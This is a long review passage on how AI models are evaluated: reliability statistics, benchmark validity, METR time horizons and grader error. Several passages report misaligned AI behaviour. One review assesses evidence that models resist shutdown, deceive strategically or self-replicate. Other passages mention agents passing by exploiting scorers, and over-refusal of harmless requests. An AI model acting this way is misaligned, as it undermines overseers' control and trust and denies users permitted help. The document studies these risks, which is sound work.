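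Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. In the first, engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, six fixes brought the failure rate below one in 1,000 inputs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence predicts. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every team. An AI developer also assumes independence when multiplying a model's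 failure rate by its monitor's.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that an observer who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10 per cent chance of lasting another 9,000. To be justified in expecting a billion hours without failure, the observer must either watch the program run without failing for about that long or have strong reasons for confidence beforehand.

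Such reasons are hard to find for software. A bridge that holds a lorry will also hold a car, but a program that handles a difficult input may fail on an easy one. A developer's record helps only a little. If a method has produced five sufficiently reliable systems out of five, and nothing else is known about it, the same kind of calculation gives a one-in-seven chance that the sixth won't be reliable enough.

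The aviation requirement was still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. One alternative was to require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidance set the assumed failure rate of safety software at no less than one in 10,000 demands, however good the software seemed, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

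Part of this argument does not apply to language models. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of over a million years. Testers can also run thousands of copies of a language model at once, which makes it easy to collect 30,000 short answers, but not to run 30,000 agent tasks that take several hours each.

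The difficulty is then judging the answers. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the marking now mattered more. An automatic grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000 will raise about 30 false alarms in 30,000 trials, which people will have to check. A grader that misses half the real failures is worse, because 30,000 trials with no flagged failures then support an upper limit on the failure rate of only 1 in 5,000.

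Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that their earlier paper set no fixed limit on the reliability anyone could demonstrate, although people had cited it for one, often 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The reliability a tester can demonstrate depends on the system, the budget and the confidence that the decision requires.

### Choosing a claim to suit the decision

An average is the right basis for a decision when each failure does limited harm and the harms add up. A company that wants an agent to answer billing questions can multiply the failure rate by the cost of a mistake and compare the result with what it pays now. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) objects that average benchmark accuracy isn't a claim about reliability, because such a claim has to state a period and operating conditions. The company can meet much of that objection by testing the agent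 on a sample of its own customers' questions instead of relying on a public benchmark.

An average is misleading when a few failures cause most of the harm. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent would still get a good average. A tester could instead weight each failure by its severity. The average would then reflect the harm better, but this wouldn't reduce the testing needed, because the rarest failures would dominate the average and the tester would need enough trials to find them.

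The amount of supervision matters too. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which fails unpredictably on 10 per cent of tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if its actions take effect without review.

Worst-case claims suit decisions about attackers and irreversible harm. If a company plans to publish a model's weights, one person who extracts a dangerous ability may be enough to cause a disaster, even if most users are harmless. The company therefore needs to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities to judge whether it crosses a capability threshold. A model that succeeds only once in twenty tries has a low average score, but it can still be dangerous if an attacker can tell which try worked.

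The main argument against worst-case reporting is that it can penalise developers for searching thoroughly. A developer that searches for a month will probably find worse behaviour than a rival that searches for a day, even if the first developer's model is safer. Reporting the effort behind each finding addresses this problem. A single alarming transcript also doesn't show how often users will encounter the behaviour, which only a representative sample can show.

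Many products face both ordinary customers and attackers, so their developers need both average-case and worst-case claims. The developer of an agent that handles refunds should know how often it makes mistakes in normal conversations and how hard a dishonest customer has to work to get an unauthorised payment. A single average over ordinary conversations and attack prompts would measure neither. Zhao notes that one round of testing can support both claims if testers record how much more common risky inputs are in the tests than in real use, and then reweight the results.

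## Reviews of benchmarks and studies of whether they agree with one another

A careful tester defines a construct, chooses items that represent it and reports how uncertain the result is. Some researchers have read benchmark papers to find out how many designers do this. Others have run the same AI models on many benchmarks to see whether those meant to measure the same construct rank the models in the same order.

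### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, then screened the titles and abstracts and left 522. In a check on 50 papers, it wrongly rejected one of the nine that a person would have kept. A team of 29 experts removed another 77 papers and answered a fixed list of questions about the rest. Their main findings were:

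- 78.2 per cent of the papers defined what the benchmark was meant to measure.
- The experts considered 47.8 per cent of those definitions contested. (The tallies in the paper's appendix, 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, would put the share slightly above half.)
- 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4 per cent offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

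Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3 per cent took all their items from readily available datasets. Items chosen for convenience can give misleading results. For example, if a benchmark borrows questions from a maths exam that bans calculators, the examiners will have picked numbers that are easy to work with, so the score won't predict how well models handle larger numbers.

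The experts often disagreed about what they had read. A second expert independently reviewed 46 of the papers and gave the same answer as the first 68 per cent of the time on average. Bean and colleagues also report kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It averaged 0.524, or moderate agreement, but was much lower for some of the main findings. Reviewers agreed on whether a paper defined its construct only 54 per cent of the time (kappa 0.073). Two people who each said yes to a random 78 per cent of papers would have agreed about 66 per cent of the time. The 78.2 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on who read which paper. Kappa was also low on whether a definition was contested (0.317) and whether a paper offered evidence of validity (0.305).

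Even perfect agreement would only have established what was written in the papers. Designers may have checked a test without writing it up, so the lack of a validity discussion in a paper doesn't prove that its benchmark is invalid. The experts also recorded only whether a paper included an argument for validity, not whether the argument was good. The review also left out tests that companies released without peer review.

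Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K compares |
|---|---|
| Define the construct | The designers say the problems need reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but don't measure the two separately |
| Measure only the construct | Slips in arithmetic lower the score, although a program could do the final calculation |
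| Choose representative items | The problems are varied, but the set has no reworded versions to catch models that are sensitive to phrasing |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | All the problems were new |
| Prepare for test items leaking into training data | The set has no secret items, and models do worse on new problems of the same kind |
| Use statistics to compare models | The designers report standard deviations over several runs |
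| Analyse the errors | The designers didn't, though later researchers did |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | The designers don't explain how school maths relates to logical reasoning in general |

Despite these gaps, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K "generally valid" as a test of school maths. They have more reservations about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only for known risks that the designers had specified in advance. Only 34 per cent stated which risks they left out. Most (79 per cent) relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, and only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

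A pass rate also does not reflect how often people make each kind of request. In one benchmark, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of hateful ones. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share it did not refuse by how often such requests appear in a collection of real conversations, and estimated about one unrefused self-harm request and seven unrefused hateful requests per 100,000 queries. The calculation assumes that the benchmark's prompts are as easy to refuse as real ones, which is often doubtful.

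### How researchers compare benchmarks

Reading papers can't show whether two benchmarks agree. Desai and colleagues ran 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They gave benchmarks with similar aims a shared label, such as "reasoning" or "refusal". They found that accuracy on the bias test BBQ correlates with reasoning.

They then left out eight benchmarks whose rankings they couldn't trust. On four, the best models scored barely higher than the typical model. On the other four, scores depended on whether models followed the answer format. One of these, bAbI, has 52 questions with two-word answers, but the instructions asked for a single word, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

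The comparison adapts a method that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959 for checking convergent and discriminant validity together. Two benchmarks of the same construct should rank models more similarly than two benchmarks of different constructs, even if the second pair shares a format. Desai and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

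They also compared the answers to individual items, using 37 benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong. A standard formula from educational testing gives each AI model a trait θ, roughly its ability, and each item a difficulty *b*. The chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)), which is 50 per cent when the two are equal and 73 per cent when θ is one unit higher. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted the formula in two ways:

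- The shared-trait version gives each AI model one θ for both benchmarks.
- The separate-trait version gives it one θ for each benchmark.

The researchers hid a fifth of the answers, fitted both versions to the rest and used them to predict the hidden answers. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a version gives a higher probability of being correct to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. If the separate-trait version predicts no better, one trait is enough to describe both benchmarks. A large gain in AUC suggests that the benchmarks measure different things.

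| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| One reasoning and one knowledge benchmark | 0.011 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

All these gains are small. Their confidence intervals are narrow, but the researchers calculated them by resampling items, not AI models, so the intervals don't show how much the gains would change with a different set of models. The correlations are stronger evidence. Desai and colleagues repeated the correlation analysis separately for models released before October 2024 and for later models, and the main results held in both groups.

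### Safety tests with the same label often disagree

On average, the correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety. Among models released since October 2024, the gap was 0.38. Pairs of benchmarks labelled bias, refusal or safety detection often had correlations near or below zero. A company could therefore look better or worse than a rival depending on which bias benchmark it chose.

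"Bias" has several legitimate definitions, so benchmarks for it can disagree without being bad. In one test in the study, DecodingTrust's fairness test, a model predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year and loses points for differences between groups. In another, on "difference awareness", a model gains points for treating groups differently where the context calls for it. A model that always treats groups alike would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

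The researchers' instructions to models in the second test may have added to the disagreement. According to their published prompts, they told models to answer as if unaware of anyone's protected characteristics, which would suppress the ability the test is meant to measure.

Some constructs combine qualities that need not go together. Doctors add up five signs to get a newborn's Apgar score, and the score is useful even if the signs don't correlate. Desai and colleagues therefore treat a weak correlation as a reason to look more closely at a benchmark, not as proof that it is faulty.

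Tests of AI agents show a similar lack of agreement. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks. Agreement between the benchmarks' rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), no more than expected by chance (p = 0.94). But the benchmarks covered three different risks: carrying out harmful requests, obeying malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails, and breaking rules to reach a target. A model that does well on one of these may well do badly on another. The result is a good argument against a single score for agent safety, but it doesn't show that any of the four benchmarks is invalid.

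Disagreement between refusal and over-refusal tests is a good sign. Designers created over-refusal tests to catch models that turn down harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.42 between the two kinds of test, so models that were better at refusing dangerous requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones. A developer that reports only its refusal score leaves out how often its model turns down harmless requests.

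### Capability tests with different labels often agree

Capability benchmarks have the opposite problem. Excluding summarisation, benchmarks with different labels correlated, on average, about as strongly as those with the same label. A model's rank on a knowledge test predicted its rank on a reasoning test about as well as its rank on another reasoning test would.

One explanation is that the tests measure the same thing. Another is that large differences in the models' general ability hid finer ones. The smallest model had half a billion parameters and the largest open one had 685 billion. If toddlers and Olympic athletes competed together in sprinting and long jump, the two rankings would look much the same, although the events require different skills. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability and suggest doing so in future work. Their result therefore shows that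 a separate "reasoning" score adds little when choosing among very different models, but it does not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same.

### What else a benchmark might be measuring

Benchmarks can also agree because they share a design. When Desai and colleagues split bias scores by group, BBQ's gender score correlated much more strongly with its race score than with other benchmarks' gender scores. Across all such comparisons, the average correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. These benchmarks don't seem to measure gender bias and race bias as distinct qualities.

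The way testers score answers may matter too. The researchers compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, and found that two benchmarks agreed more if both used a language model as the grader. This effect was stronger than that of sharing a label. However, every benchmark graded by a language model was a refusal test, and all but one of the refusal tests were graded this way, so it is hard to separate the effect of the grader from the effect of the subject. The one exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, is more informative because it ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like the other refusal tests. *BenchBrowser* (2026) likewise warns that different metrics and grading rules can change how models rank on nominally the same skill.

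Like BBQ accuracy, DecodingTrust's fairness score tracked something other than its label. It correlated more strongly with knowledge tests than with other bias tests, by 0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.24). A model that knows more about real inequality may predict larger income gaps between groups, and so get a worse fairness score. To check their method, the researchers applied it to OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, which fitted its own label much better than any capability label.

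These mislabelled scores matter because companies report them. OpenAI, for GPT-5, and Anthropic, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, each reported BBQ accuracy as their only bias benchmark. Buyers who compare models on this score may mostly be comparing how well the models reason.

Refusals can similarly make scores misleading. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer 666 of its 1,000 sampled questions, and the researchers counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A low WMDP score may therefore provide little reassurance if someone can bypass the refusals.

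### Grading the evidence on loss of control

Researchers can compare benchmarks this way only if there are many tests and they are cheap to run. For some of the most serious risks there are only a few experiments, each with its own set-up, so reviewers have to judge the experiments one by one. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) does this for the risk that developers will no longer be able to predict or steer an AI system reliably. The European Union's code of practice requires developers of the most capable models to assess this risk.

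The review covers 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, resistance to being shut down and a model's ability to make working copies of itself. Three raters judged each study's construct validity, content validity and external validity (whether the result would hold outside the experiment) as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority rating was final.

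Fixed rules turned each study's ratings into a verdict. A single "insufficient" rating made the study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, the study's findings determined whether the property was judged plausible or implausible, and the ratings determined how strongly. The judgment was "weakly" plausible or implausible if most ratings were "caution", and "highly" plausible or implausible if most were "reasonable". Uuk and colleagues then combined the verdicts for each property.

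Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because the only two studies disagreed, and situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible. No study was rated "reasonable" for external validity. In one experiment on self-preservation, for example, a harmful action was the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal, so the model may just have been solving the problem it was given.

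"Weakly plausible" describes the quality and direction of the evidence, and doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. Better evidence may be hard to get because researchers can't responsibly let a model try to escape in the real world. The most dangerous properties might therefore never get a high rating for external validity, even if models have them.

The verdicts depend a good deal on how strict the raters are. With stricter ratings, strategic deception would be the only property still weakly plausible. With more generous ones, deception and agency (the ability to plan and act independently) would become highly plausible, and situational awareness would go from implausible to plausible. The three raters were also not fully independent, because all were affiliated with the Future of Life Institute and had access to the same AI-generated critiques of the studies.

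Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results, so it is more notable that they rated no property above weakly plausible. The studies tested only models released by mid-2025, more than a year before the review appeared, so its verdicts are weak evidence about the abilities of current models.

### The case for publishing every answer

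Outsiders could check many of these findings if testers published each model's answer to each item, not just the average score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that testers release the items, test conditions, answers and marks in a common format as standard practice. It also introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

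They use a set of bAbI questions meant to test deduction to show what such data can reveal. In a typical item, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must say what Emily is afraid of. They grouped the items by which models answered them correctly. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" fell into another. If the items measured only deduction, the groups should not have depended on which animal was the answer. The models' scores apparently reflected a preference for certain animals as well as any skill at deduction, which an average score would not have shown.

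Item-level data can also reveal faulty questions. Normally, models that do well on the rest of a test are more likely to get an item right. On a few items in the knowledge test MMLU, stronger models did no better than weaker ones, or did worse. Such an item may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, so a person should check it.

One objection to publishing test items is that they will end up in training data. According to the paper, developers can filter out test items more easily if they know what the items are. That helps only with developers who want to filter them. To guard against other developers, testers could keep some items secret, delay publication or give access only to verified researchers, though by the paper's own account these safeguards are unproven. Restricted access seems best for tests of dangerous knowledge, where the questions themselves may be sensitive.

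Another objection is that someone has to convert the data, check it and pay to maintain the collection, although testers already have the models' answers and would not have to run the models again. Many AI models also share training data or descend from one another, so the 444 models in OpenEval are not independent test-takers, and methods designed for human exams may give misleading results.

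## Statistical models of test scores

A tester who has kept every answer can work out how far to trust the average score, but first has to decide what the average should estimate. If a model gets 70 of 100 items right, the tester may want to know how well it does on those 100 items, or how well it would do on all similar items. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalised accuracy". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, as AI 800-3.

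### Two kinds of accuracy

Suppose the model always gets 60 of the 100 items right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. Its benchmark accuracy is 70 per cent. A single run may give 67 or 73 because results on the last 20 items vary, but the average over many runs will approach 70. Its generalised accuracy is less certain. Another set of 100 items might contain more of the kind it always gets wrong, and repeating the original set cannot rule that out.

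The calculation needs two variances. *W* measures how much the model's marks vary when it repeats the same item. It is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the items, where *p* is the success rate on an item, and here it equals 0.05. *B* measures how much the success rates vary from item to item, and here it is 0.16. With *n* items and *k* runs of each, the standard errors are:

- √(*W* / *nk*) for benchmark accuracy
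- √(*B* / *n* + *W* / *nk*) for generalised accuracy

Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95 per cent margin of error, in percentage points:

| Test | Answers collected | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items, 1 run each | 100 | ±4.4 | ±9.0 |
| 100 items, 4 runs each | 400 | ±2.2 | ±8.1 |
| 100 items, 100 runs each | 10,000 | ±0.4 | ±7.9 |
| 400 items, 1 run each | 400 | ±2.2 | ±4.5 |

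Repeating the test reduces only the part of the error that comes from *W*, so the margin for generalised accuracy on 100 items never falls below 7.8 points. Using the same effort to test new items reduces the margin much more.

Many testers take the standard deviation of the marks and divide it by the square root of the number of items. In the example, this gives 9.0 points for a single run, which is right for generalised accuracy but about twice what it should be for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, has a chart with the same pattern for GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Some pairs of models on such a chart may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A company could truthfully say that its model beat a rival's on GPQA-Diamond without good evidence that the model is better at hard science questions in general.

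### Modelling the items

Keller and colleagues recommend a technique that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation, the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM). A simple version works as follows:

1. The tester starts from the formula that Desai and colleagues used to compare benchmarks, in which the AI model's ability minus the item's difficulty sets the chance of a correct answer. The scale is log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a difference of 2 means a chance of 88 per cent.
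2. Each AI model's ability is a fixed unknown number, while the difficulties are random draws from a bell curve. The word "mixed" refers to this combination.
3. A computer finds the abilities, and the width of the bell curve, that best explain the recorded answers.
4. To get generalised accuracy, the tester averages the chance of success over the whole bell curve.

The last step matters because performance on an item of average difficulty isn't the same as average performance. For example, a model with an ability of 2 has a 98, 88 and 50 per cent chance of success on items of difficulty −2, 0 and 2. If the three difficulties are equally common, its average chance of success is 79 per cent, compared with 88 per cent on the middle item.

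Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on the answers of 22 leading language models to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a knowledge test in several languages). Their estimates of generalised accuracy were close to those from simpler methods, but with narrower confidence intervals. The intervals are narrower because the method makes more assumptions, such as that item difficulty follows a bell curve. If a benchmark instead consists of a clump of easy items and a clump of hard ones, the narrow interval may be wrong. The method gives testers ways to check its assumptions against the data.

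It also estimates the difficulty of every question. GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than its physics or biology questions. The question writers had labelled each question by level, from hard undergraduate to expert, but the typical difficulty for the models was almost the same at every level. Either different questions are hard for people and for language models, or the writers misjudged how hard the questions are for people.

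Similar average scores can come from different patterns of success. On BIG-Bench Hard, a group of the models scored roughly 83 per cent on two tasks. "Penguins in a Table" consists of word problems about small tables of data, while in "Formal Fallacies" the model decides whether a logical argument is valid. The models were more consistent on each individual Penguins question than on each Formal Fallacies question, but their success varied more from one Penguins question to another.

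When an AI model averages 83 per cent on a task, the variance of a single mark is 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14. This is the sum of *B* and *W*, so at the same average, a task with more variation between questions must have less within them. A developer who wants to improve a model's score on Penguins can look for the questions that models keep getting wrong, and a tester who wants a better estimate needs new questions. On Formal Fallacies, repeating the same questions improves the estimate more than it does on Penguins. Users could also ask a question several times and take the majority answer, though this only helps if the model gets that question right more often than not.

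### Human working time as a scale

Most people can't tell what an ability of 2 on a log-odds scale means in practice. METR's time horizon is an attempt to express ability in a familiar unit, the time that skilled people need for a task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its test tasks. It takes a geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives very long times less influence than an ordinary average would. AI agents then try each task, usually six times. METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

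chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(log *H* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, and *s* sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. *H* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the fitted curve gives a 50 per cent probability of success. The agent may not have attempted any task of exactly that length.

A model's time horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. METR's 2025 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent (quoted in tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). Extending the same curve would put its 99 per cent horizon at about half a minute. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. If faults made 2 per cent of the tasks impossible,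 even a perfect agent could not reach 99 per cent.

An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of the same length as its 50 per cent horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

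The latest figures come from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR needed new tasks because models could already complete nearly all the old ones. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the resulting estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours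 were unreliable.

When almost all of a model's failures are on a handful of long tasks, small choices in the analysis also matter more. In March, METR (2026) described correcting a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that discourages extreme estimates. The correction lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on older ones.

By June the problem affected a safety assessment. METR (2026) tried to set an upper limit on the abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release by running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but couldn't. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on the trend across earlier models and on information from Anthropic. It had also seen the model misread subtle instructions and make poor choices on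 an open-ended research task.

Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. If two people attempt each of fifty new 32-hour tasks, METR has to pay for 3,200 hours of specialist work. Human time is also a less natural measure once models outperform the people who were timed. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

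The other difficulty is that programs can't mark some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the open-ended tasks in the November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The 27-hour figure covers only tasks with checkable answers, so it can't be generalised to all research work.

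The human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about these times. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. An error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon without changing the rate of growth. A possible exception is that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, making the growth in horizons look slower than it was.

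Even when the doubling time is steady, some doublings can also take more improvement than others. METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed this assumption using results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that took 30. Outside that range the assumption held fairly well. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian recommends reading horizons together with plots that show such irregularities, especially as testers add longer tasks. The doubling time is the best-supported part of METR's results, with much stronger support than a claim that a model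 can do "a day's work".

### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Someone who wants to put an agent to work needs to know more than its success rate, even on a good scale. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately, with twelve metrics in four groups:

| Quality | How they measured it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times. For a task with success rate *p*, the score is (2*p* − 1)². They also compared the agent's actions and costs across runs | A task that always fails scores 1, and so does one that always succeeds. A task that succeeds half the time scores 0 |
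| Robustness | Divide accuracy under altered conditions by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 | A fall from 80 to 60 per cent scores 0.75 |
| Predictability | The agent states its confidence after each task. The score is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result | An agent that is 90 per cent confident and wrong scores 0.19 on that task |
| Safety | 1 minus the chance of breaking a rule times the average severity | Breaking a rule on 10 per cent of tasks, with average severity 0.5, scores 0.95 |

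The altered conditions were reworded instructions, tools that failed 20 per cent of the time, and changed data formats. The tasks came from GAIA, a test of general assistants that can browse the web and handle files, and τ-bench, a simulation of customer service.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many still did worse when an instruction was reworded. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order, which makes them harder to audit.

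Models improved more at predicting their own success. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to their success rate. But an agent that reports 70 per cent confidence on every task and succeeds on 70 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, and its user still can't tell which results to check. Models' confidence separated successes from failures better than before on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

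These scores are not as independent of accuracy as the approach suggests. If an agent succeeds half the time on every task and always states 50 per cent confidence, its predictability score is 0.75. With a 90 per cent success rate and matching confidence, it would score 0.91, even though its stated confidence would still not distinguish its successes from its failures. The consistency formula gives an agent a score of 1 on a task it always fails, and that score drops to 0 if the agent improves enough to succeed on half its attempts. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that smaller models are often more consistent because larger ones have more ways of approaching a problem, but some of the difference may come from small models failing the same tasks every time.

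They acknowledge that their choice of metrics is subjective, and that two benchmarks with a single agent set-up for each are a narrow sample. Even so, the individual findings about rewording and repeated runs don't depend on how the scores are combined. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on this work to argue that repeated runs should be a basic requirement and not just a way to reduce uncertainty. Even when repeated runs add little precision to generalised accuracy, they are the only way to find out whether an agent behaves consistently from one run to the next.

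### Errors in the marking

All these calculations depend on marks that can be wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 for their main results. Accuracy was considerably higher on these tasks than on the full set, and predictability was better for almost every agent. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because a faulty key gives the same wrong mark every time.

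Automated graders make mistakes that bias scores. Suppose a grader accepts 95 per cent of correct answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. A model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent will score 86.5, and one with a true accuracy of 50 per cent will score 52.5, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 34. Adding items or runs makes the scores more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Testers can correct for it by having people mark a sample of the answers to estimate the grader's two error rates. The correction fails if these rates differ between models, for example because the grader is more likely to accept answers written in its own style.

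Testers often don't publish the information needed for this. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported neither kappa nor any similar measure of agreement between graders. Caban picked the papers to cover known problems, so the share may not hold for the whole field. He also warns that errors at different stages multiply. If a test keeps 70 per cent of its validity when the tasks are generated, 80 per cent when users are simulated and 75 per cent when answers are marked, it keeps 42 per cent overall. He presents this as a rule of thumb, and it is hard to say what a percentage of validity would be. He also cites a study in which agents' success rates on τ-bench changed by up to 9 points depending on which language model simulated the customer.

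Agents can also be scored as passing by exploiting the scorer without doing the task. METR searches its records for such runs with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before it calculates a horizon.

### What the items have to represent

How useful generalised accuracy is depends on the population of items it describes. The formulas treat benchmark items as a random sample, but in practice people write the items or collect what is available. "Similar items" therefore means items that the same process would have produced. A hospital that wants to know how well a model will answer its patients learns little from a narrow interval around a score on exam questions, because the interval doesn't account for the difference between exam questions and patients' questions.

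METR's tasks illustrate how large that difference can be. They are self-contained, have clear success criteria and need no knowledge of an existing project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole rather than with automatic checks. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. The interval from 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 does not include any of that variation.

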